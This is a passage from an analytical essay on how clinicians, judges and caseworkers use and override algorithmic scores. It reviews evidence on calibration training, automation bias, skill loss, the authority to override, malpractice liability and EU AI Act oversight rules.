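Missing inputs can matter as much as those the program used. The sepsis model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues left such scores out on the developer's advice. As a result, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, had no usable score before sepsis began. If the screen shows a low number or nothing for these patients, staff may be reassured. Displaying "No estimate: blood count missing" would prevent that.

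Users need to see a model's accuracy for different groups of patients, as well as its overall accuracy. In the Boston hospitals, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 among patients under 34 and 0.75 among those over 69, who were ten times as likely to develop sepsis. The overall figure of 0.86 would mislead a nurse on a ward for older patients.

The local record should count errors as staff encounter them, which for the sepsis model means per alert. It is most useful when it covers cases where staff and the machine disagree. Among the emergency patients in Türkiye, when the physician saw a finding and the program did not, the finding was present 33% of the time. A physician who sees that figure beside the program's "no finding" has good reason to order a scan if missing a finding would be dangerous.

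The screen should also show how the hospital determined the outcomes. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the alert would then count as correct partly because the doctor acted on it. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests that the switch did little to inflate the count. But the old version was already sending alerts before the switch, so the comparison can't show how much alerts in general inflate it.

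## Training people to evaluate machine probabilities

An on-screen note such as "28 of the last 100 patients here with a score near 40% had pneumonia" helps only doctors who know how to use it. A doctor who has never worked with base rates may still take the 40% at face value, and one who doesn't know how accurate their own estimates are can't tell how far to adjust them. Researchers have tried to teach volunteer forecasters, intelligence analysts and physicians to use base rates and to judge the accuracy of their own estimates.

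### Five abilities

| What the practitioner must be able to do | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Reason from the base rate | Reading a program's 40% as 40% in a clinic where pneumonia is much rarer than in the program's training data |
| State their own probability and learn how accurate it is | Giving up a good judgement, or defending a poor one |
| Know which facts the program did not use | Forgetting the patient's history once the program's number appears |
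| Know which evidence the program shares with them | Double counting |
| Recognise cases unlike those in the program's tests | Trusting a score checked only on adults when the patient is a child |

The second ability takes the longest to acquire because it requires a record of past estimates and outcomes. Suppose a doctor has given ten patients an 80% chance of pneumonia and six of them had it. A perfectly calibrated doctor would see six or fewer cases about one time in eight, so this record is weak evidence of miscalibration. If 24 out of 40 such patients had it, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the doctor should treat their own "80%" as nearer 60%.

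As well as recognising unfamiliar cases, people need to expect unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* notes that radiologists tend to overlook subtle abnormalities or misclassify ambiguous ones but rarely report findings that don't exist, whereas AI models sometimes do. A radiologist who checks a model's work as they would a colleague's, by looking for what it missed, may not check whether the findings it reported are real.

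### An exercise

A short exercise can combine most of these abilities. A patient comes to a clinic where 10% of similar patients have pneumonia. The doctor finds a fever and crackling breath sounds, which together have a likelihood ratio of 3, and sees a shadow on the X-ray. A program that uses only the X-ray gives a 40% chance of pneumonia. Its developers trained it on a group of patients, 30% of whom had pneumonia, and tested it on adults. The clinic treats patients whose chance of pneumonia is above 30%. What is this patient's chance of pneumonia?

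The doctor should write down an estimate before looking at the program's. The base rate gives odds of 1 to 9, and the examination raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

The program's 40% is odds of 2 to 3. The odds among its training patients were 3 to 7, so the image multiplied the odds by about 1.56. If fever and shadows are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis, the examination and the image are separate evidence, and the doctor can multiply the odds from the examination by 1.56 to get a probability of 34%. The patient should receive treatment.

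| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Examination and program, starting from the clinic's base rate | 34% |
| Takes the program's 40% at face value, then adds the examination | 67% |
| Correct method, but also adds the doctor's own view of the shadow (likelihood ratio 2.57) | 57% |
| Correct method, after learning that the shadow is an old scar | 25% |

The method in the second row ignores the base rate, and the one in the third counts the shadow twice. Both lead to treatment, as the correct method does, so a doctor could make either mistake without noticing. The last row changes the decision. If an X-ray from two years ago shows the same shadow, and the shadow was the program's only reason for concern, the program's result adds no evidence and the doctor's estimate returns to 25%. If the patient were nine years old, the doctor would not know how much to trust a 40% from this program and would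 have to rely on the examination and further tests.

The exercise is meant to teach doctors whether each fact should raise or lower the estimate, and roughly by how much. Doctors don't do this arithmetic for every patient.

### What brief training did for forecasters

The best-known evidence that such lessons work comes from the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournament. In the first year, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to probability training, scenario training or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Most were American men, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to find a group of similar past events, average several estimates, extrapolate trends, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Scenario training taught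 them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question had an average Brier score of 0.40 with probability training and 0.44 without it. The tournament's scores ran from 0 to 2, so the gain is about 0.02 on the usual 0-to-1 scale for yes-or-no questions. Training improved calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence, and it also improved resolution, the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

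Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment for all four years and found a gain in each:

| Year | Score without training | Score with probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The later versions added lessons on politics, such as who holds power and how institutions behave. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes (groups of similar past events) were more accurate, but using the political lessons was not linked to accuracy. Because forecasters chose which boxes to tick, these results are only weak evidence about which lessons matter.

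Training helped people at different levels of cognitive ability about equally in the last three years. That is encouraging for hospitals, which can't hire only people who would do well without training, even if Ming's pilot might make that tempting.

The gain is less certain for people new to the task. Chang and colleagues found that training improved newcomers' scores by 10%, 3% and 7% in years two to four, but each result could be due to chance. Training improved returning forecasters' scores by 13% and 9% in years two and three, but these people had chosen to come back. The analysis also left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the same tournament and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The trained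 newcomers wrote longer explanations, averaging 42.5 words compared with 29. These results suggest that the training has a small effect, which a study of a few hundred people can easily miss.

IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested a course that also covered statistical models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that the SAGE team gave some of its 547 paid online participants about 30 minutes of cartoon training and gave the others popular articles about forecasting. The cartoons taught probabilistic reasoning, explained how each model worked, and warned against trusting a model too much or too little. Trained forecasters afterwards did better by 0.56 standard deviations. The four years in the table show effects of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 on a similar measure, so this is a successful replication. But no group took the course without the material on models,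 so it is unclear whether that part helped.

The competition also showed that using a model's forecast takes skill. Seeing the models' predictions improved the accuracy of skilled participants but not of average ones.

All of these gains concern a person's own forecasts. Training might help a person less when they work with a modern AI forecaster, because the AI can already look up base rates. Someone who learns to start from the same base rate becomes more accurate, but their errors may also become more like the AI's. A test of training for joint forecasting would have to compare how much trained and untrained people improve the AI's forecast.

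### Daily feedback and the weather

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated professionals. Mellers and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Murphy and Winkler that found high calibration in forecasts of rain, and similar results for expert bridge players and racetrack bettors. All three groups learn the outcomes quickly and unambiguously, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home with a 20% chance of pneumonia may never learn whether the patient had it.

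A forecaster who repeats a calibrated model's probabilities will also be calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't show that forecasters add anything to a weather model. The classic studies date from the 1980s, before AI weather models, so they can't show what a forecaster adds to one. A weather service could measure this more easily than a hospital could, by having forecasters record a probability before they see the models' output and scoring both the forecasters and the models the next day. These scores would also show when forecasters deserve more weight, such as on days with unusual local storms.

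Other professions have tried to supply the missing feedback through training. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. During the three to four hours of training, people answer general knowledge questions, say how sure they are, and see how their confidence compares with their results. They also learn an "equivalent bet" test. An analyst who claims to be 90% sure imagines choosing between a prize for being right and the same prize from a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. If the analyst would rather spin the wheel, they are less than 90% sure.

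Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. When asked for ranges they were 90% sure contained the right figure, they gave ranges that were too narrow at first and better afterwards. When asked whether statements were true, they were underconfident at first and even more so afterwards. Improvement on one task was not associated with improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general without making them better at judging when they were right. The study had no untrained group, but practice alone would not be expected to make people worse on one of the tasks.

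A course that teaches everyone to be less sure will help overconfident doctors but harm underconfident ones, who may then give up correct answers when a program gives different ones. Trainers therefore need to know whether each person is overconfident or underconfident in the kind of judgement that person actually makes.

When outcomes arrive late or not at all, a supervisor can still assess a trainee's reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score 55,463 explanations from the tournament for sixty patterns, such as the use of statistics or oversimplification. Forecasters' average scores correlated at 0.51 with their accuracy, and were better for identifying weak forecasters than for picking out the best. Human raters did worse, and they gave higher marks to longer explanations, although length was essentially unrelated to forecast accuracy. A supervisor who judges a trainee's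 reasoning by how thorough it looks may make the same mistake.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

Physicians' courses usually teach how AI works and where it fails, and the results have been less reassuring. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see the recommendations unchanged and the other half to see recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

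| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The score averages all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, physicians lost about 28 points in each of the other three. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

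In the trial, 20 hours of training did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. The training may still have helped, but everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have been affected more or less. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 physicians in a companion trial in Pakistan, all of whom had AI training. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, and took no longer. The model improved the physicians' scores, but there was no complementarity, because the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

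That gain is far larger than the 2 points that Goh and colleagues found among American physicians. Physicians with a model scored about the same in both trials, 71% in Pakistan and 76% in the United States. The gains differ mostly because physicians without a model scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. The model may therefore have helped the physicians in Pakistan more even without the course.

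Clinical experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable, and recommends teaching the limits of AI early. Some medical schools are starting to do this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot of a lecture and a chatbot exercise for second-year students.

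### Learning one model's mistakes

General warnings leave a doctor to guess which of a model's answers to doubt. Training could instead cover a particular model's errors, for example by showing radiologists that their program often mistakes old scars for pneumonia. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they had already learned their tool's typical errors through continued use, and now checked the kinds of findings it often got wrong more carefully.

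People can feel they have learned a tool's weaknesses when they have only become used to it. Radiologists at the American health system came to reject far fewer of an AI's positive findings, and nobody could tell which of the two had happened. Dratsch's experiment showed radiologists ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one to build their trust. A hospital that introduces a program with a few impressive examples does the same thing unintentionally.

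*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested helping physicians spot specific AI errors as they made decisions. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light rating its advice on each case. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

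The cues therefore provided a benefit that training had not. The gain was about half the size of the loss among physicians in Qazi's trial, though the model was different and the comparison is loose. The method works only if the three models detect the error. The researchers planted these errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. A mistake that leading models share would get a green light, which might make it harder to catch than if no light were shown.

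These trials don't show whether training on a model's own errors is better than a general course in AI literacy, because every physician took the general course and no group practised on one model's mistakes. Specific training could plausibly work better, since human-AI pairs tended to do better in experiments where people were told which answers had been right. A direct trial would randomly assign physicians to a general course or to the same number of hours on past cases from the program they use, then test both groups on new cases. The test should include kinds of errors that were not in the practice cases, because physicians who learn to look for errors involving scars, for example, may become less alert to others.

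If a program is wrong in 5% of cases, a random set of 40 practice cases contains about two errors, too few to show any pattern. A trainer can instead select a set in which half of the program's answers are wrong, but trainees may then conclude that the program is wrong half the time and reject good advice. A second set with the real error rate would correct that impression.

### Losing the skill to judge alone

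Even a well-trained doctor may lose skill by working with AI every day. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres began using AI to help find adenomas.

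| Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before the centres introduced it | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after the centres introduced it | 22.4% |
| With AI | 25.3% |

The 6-point drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network) means that doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The odds of finding one were still about 30% lower after adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News they had not expected such a large and consistent drop, especially since every doctor in the study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

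The study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients, so another change at the same time, such as in the workload or the mix of patients, could explain part of the drop. Another reason for caution is that detection with AI, in the last row of the table, was also lower than detection without it had been before. That is odd if the AI helps and the patients are comparable. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors had become so much worse that the AI's help did not make up for it.

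Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, points out a further consequence in Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. Earlier randomised trials found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. If those doctors already used AI regularly, their unassisted results may have been worse than normal, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is. The same problem could affect any experiment that measures people's unassisted performance after years of working with a machine.

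More than a year later, the question remains open. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reported a discussion among American health leaders in November 2026. Eric Poon of Duke Health said that clinicians are already uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and asked which skills they need to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at MetroHealth, had once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He said that the technology later improved until surgeons rarely needed to open it.

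The example is a fair warning against preserving every old skill, but a surgeon doesn't have to check opinions from the instruments. A doctor whose job is to catch an AI's errors needs to be able to read the image. If the hospital gives up that job, as it might for X-rays that the AI reads far better than doctors do, the skill matters only when the system is down.

Regular practice without AI might prevent this loss of skill, but the colonoscopy study did not test it, so any schedule is a guess. If doctors find adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without, doing one in ten without AI also means missing an adenoma in about three more patients per 1,000. Practice on recorded cases avoids these misses but doesn't train doctors to steer the camera.

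In radiology and diagnosis, doctors can record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This gives them practice on every case, and patients still benefit from the AI's advice. The hospital can also continuously measure doctors' unassisted accuracy and notice a decline within months. But this only works as practice if doctors make an effort with the first answer, and some may start typing a quick guess once they know the AI's answer will follow.

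### Models that change every few months

One objection to this training is that it goes out of date. A course built around GPT-4o covered an old model within a year or so. If a hospital repeated a 20-hour course every three months, each doctor would spend two working weeks a year on it. At the $3.60 a minute that Agarwal and colleagues use for a radiologist's time, each course would cost about $4,300 per radiologist.

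The objection applies most strongly to training on specific errors. A new version of a model may stop mistaking scars for pneumonia and start missing small fractures. A radiologist who still watches for the old error will then be worse off than one with no expectations. The training may go out of date without anyone noticing, because software suppliers can change a model without changing the interface.

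Most of the abilities in the first table do not depend on the model. In the exercise, only three facts were specific to the program: 30% of its training patients had pneumonia, it used only the image, and its developers had tested it only on adults. A hospital could put the new facts on one page after each update, and a doctor who had learned the method could apply them immediately. Forecasting evidence supports separating the general method from the facts about a particular program. Mellers and colleagues' 45-minute module improved forecasts for the rest of a season lasting eight months or more, although the questions kept changing.

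Staff need a faster way than a course to learn the errors specific to a model. A hospital that keeps past X-rays with known outcomes can run a new version of the model on them before anyone uses it, then show staff a sample of the cases where the old and new versions disagree. A 45-minute session costs about $160 of a radiologist's time. This would be practical for a classifier, which gives one answer per image, but it is harder for a chatbot, whose errors depend on what the doctor types. With a chatbot, a hospital may do better to keep the prompt and version unchanged than to retrain staff for each change.

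Faster training can't answer the second part of the objection. As models improve, they make fewer errors, so a doctor has to pick out a smaller share of cases to be of any use and has fewer errors to learn from. The doctor's record is then a better guide than a fixed schedule. If the AI is more accurate than the staff, fewer than half of the staff's overrides are right, and a training session on the new version doesn't bring that share back above half, the hospital has a reason to change who decides those cases.

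## Authority, time and liability for those who override

A doctor with a good record of spotting a program's mistakes can still be unable to act on them. In a clinic that treats patients above a 30% chance of pneumonia, the doctor who remembered an old shadow lowered the program's estimate from 40% to 15%. That doctor can withhold the antibiotics only with standing, meaning the authority, time, information and legal protection to question a machine's output and act on the doubt.

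| Part of standing | What happens to this doctor without it |
|---|---|
| A formal right to override | Clinic rules require treatment above 30% on the program's number |
| Time to use the right | The next patient is waiting, so the doctor never looks for the old X-ray |
| Information beyond the score | The old X-ray is in another hospital's system |
| A record that makes overrides reviewable | Nobody finds out whether doubts like this one are usually right |
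| Protection from blame | The doctor prescribes in order not to answer for a departure |

Hospitals and public agencies usually give staff the authority to override a score without settling how much time they have to do so or who is liable. Studies of courts and child-protection offices, where officials have been free to override scores for years, show how much difference that can make.

### Bail judges

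Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A judge decides whether someone who has been arrested goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. Under state law, the judge's only aim is to release most people while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each risk and recommended detention for the 16% with the highest score for a new arrest.

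The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and they often did. Across 37,855 cases, they detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

Those overrides are hard to evaluate because when a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if free. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for everyone below that score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone did not make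 a judge look unskilled.

The judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been, a gap of about 15% of the average rate. At the court's release rate of 83%, that comes to roughly 750 extra people who missed court or were arrested again. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than they would have by releasing people at random.

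The successful judges were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, overrode about as often, and did so for similar-looking defendants. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, and misconduct rates among their defendants did not improve.

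The law here forbids judges from pursuing any goal besides minimizing arrests and missed hearings, which weakens the objection that they had other aims. The results were also similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. However, an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime, and the algorithm's figures are estimates that depend on the extended line, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

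These judges had the right to override but little time or opportunity to learn more about the case. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant a question, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The good and bad judges worked under the same conditions, so haste can't explain the difference between them, but it may help explain why so few had anything useful to add.

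### Child-protection screening

Staff on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool introduced in August 2016 gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be taken into care is in the top bands, the screen marks the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to override this.

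For a time, a software fault fed some wrong inputs into the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that the workers were right, since social workers opened a case or offered services for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

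Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory and 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's signature may have contributed, though most of the inflated scores were also only slightly too high.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could open the underlying records, where the family's history was correct, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired afterwards might not have noticed the fault. The study examined an unplanned fault in retrospect, so it can't separate the effect of access to the records from the effect of experience.

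*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Colorado that gives stronger evidence. It followed 4,681 children over 17 months in a county where teams of about five workers review each report and must agree on what to do. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be taken into care within two years. The score was based on the family's past contact with the agency and left out the new allegation, which only the team had. Workers didn't have to look at the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

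Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about 30% of families, the same share as before, and did not send more investigators to the children with the highest scores. They chose better on other grounds, as investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children the teams decided not to visit were safer.

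When the score was on the screen, teams wrote more often in their notes about who had custody, about siblings, and about what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the tool helped by saving workers from piecing together the family's history, which left them more attention for the allegation. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams noted uncertainty.

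The trial therefore shows augmentation, but its evidence for complementarity is weaker. It could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of a rule to investigate the top 30% of scores, using assumptions that favoured the rule. The teams did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. A simpler check looked at children with the top score whom teams chose not to visit. These children later suffered 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 more when teams had it, so requiring teams with the tool to investigate every top score would have prevented little harm.

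A second randomised trial had results in the same direction. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors kept their discretion. Those who saw a risk score alongside the usual case records directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

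It is tempting to conclude that discretion works in child protection and fails in court, but the studies asked different questions:

| | Bail judges | Colorado teams |
|---|---|---|
| Right to override | Unrestricted | Unrestricted within state law |
| Who decides | One judge | About five workers, unanimously |
| Time | Hearing usually under five minutes, after the decision | At least 15 minutes for about a quarter of reports |
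| Information beyond the score | Charges, address, an officer's notes | The allegation itself, full family records |
| Compared with | The algorithm alone | The same teams without the score |

The bail judges might also have done better with the algorithm than without it, but nobody measured that. Still, the two settings differ as the idea of standing would predict. The Colorado teams always had a relevant fact that the score left out, and they had colleagues to discuss it with. No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

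### Who takes the blame

The front of a modern car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system often protects the system's reputation instead, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the indirect reading operators relied on was wrong. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the faulty filters that set it off, and designers had given the operators a control panel that misled them.

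A radiologist who signs 100 AI-assisted reports a day could be in a similar position. The hospital chose the software and the pace of work, and the manufacturer chose the threshold, but a patient's lawyer will see the radiologist's name on the report.

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 tested how jurors might treat that radiologist. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about lawsuits over a missed finding. In one, a radiologist had failed to see bleeding in a stroke patient's brain:

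| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. The mistake looked much worse when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that was right, but not when the AI had made the same mistake.

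Unlike real jurors, these participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. But a radiologist who expects to be judged like this has a reason to agree with the AI that has nothing to do with the patient. Suppose that missing a bleed does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, so that the right threshold for reporting a bleed is 10%. Suppose also that every missed bleed ends in court, that the radiologist dreads losing a lawsuit as much as ten false alarms, and that the chance of losing is 50% if the AI did not flag the bleed and 75% if it did. Without a flag, a miss is as bad for the radiologist as 9 + 0.50 × 10 = 14 false alarms, and the radiologist's personal threshold falls to 1/15, or 6.7%. With a flag, a miss is as bad as 9 + 0.75 × 10 = 16.5 false alarms, and the threshold falls to 5.7%. If two patients each have a 6% chance of a bleed after the radiologist has weighed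 all the evidence, the radiologist will report a bleed only in the one the AI flagged, although on the patients' interests alone the radiologist would report neither.

Recording an unaided judgement before seeing the AI's result may also reduce the penalty for the doctor. In the follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged the bleeding. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

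Other evidence suggests that the pressure is weaker in treatment decisions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* asked American laypeople and German physicians to judge a fictional doctor. Both groups thought better of a doctor who accepted the AI's advice when it matched standard care. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor accepted it made no significant difference. So a doctor who rejects unusual advice and follows standard care seems fairly safe, while one who departs from both seems to be at risk.

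Incentives of this kind appear to change real decisions. The economist Albright studied Kentucky's bail judges, who already had an algorithm's risk predictions when the state added recommendations based on them. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, even though they gave judges no new information about risk. The likely reason is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has an excuse if it goes wrong. The result was more releases, which may have been a good thing, but the excuse would have protected judges equally well if the advice had been bad.

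Elections have the opposite effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after. Defendants' misconduct changed little, so the greater scrutiny did not improve the judges' decisions.

Of 20 health professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 3 raised the legal risk of not following a tool, and 2 thought its records could help them justify a decision. Lawsuits are still rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Malpractice law compares a doctor with customary practice, but there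 is no settled custom yet for using AI. A doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one.

### What the law requires

European law covers oversight in more detail than protection for the overseer. The EU's AI Act classes most health-care AI as high-risk (Hekler and Buettner, 2026, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*). The Act's high-risk list also includes systems that help courts apply the law or help public bodies decide on benefits. Under Article 14 of the text adopted in 2024, developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under Article 4, developers and users should ensure that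 their staff have sufficient AI literacy.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk AI were originally due to follow in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 4 and postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so the dates in the 2024 text may no longer apply.

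Of the five parts of standing, the Act is strong on the formal right and on information about the system. It requires users to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but a log of the machine's outputs won't contain the doctor's reasons. It sets no minimum time for a review and offers no defence to a doctor whose careful override turns out badly.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives the person being judged a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene.

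A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Outside credit, the same reasoning could apply in any office where a low score almost always settles the outcome. Whether a human made the decision would then depend on how people use the score, and a right to override that nobody uses is poor evidence that a human decided.

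American rules vary by state. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or other qualified professional. But how long the professional spends on each file still depends largely on the insurer.

### How much freedom to allow

For a yes-or-no judgement, the effect of overrides on accuracy is simple to work out:

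change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

If doctors override 18% of the AI's answers and are right 40% of the time when they do, they lose 3.6 points of accuracy compared with the AI alone. If they override 2% and are right 80% of the time, they gain 1.2 points. If they never override, the hospital pays them to sign off on the AI's answers with no change in accuracy.

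Unrestricted freedom to override made most of the bail judges worse than their algorithm, but strict rules, or enough fear of lawsuits, would have stopped the Colorado teams from using what the caller had told them. Freedom to override is most valuable where people regularly have relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, so rules should try to allow overrides based on such facts and discourage the rest.

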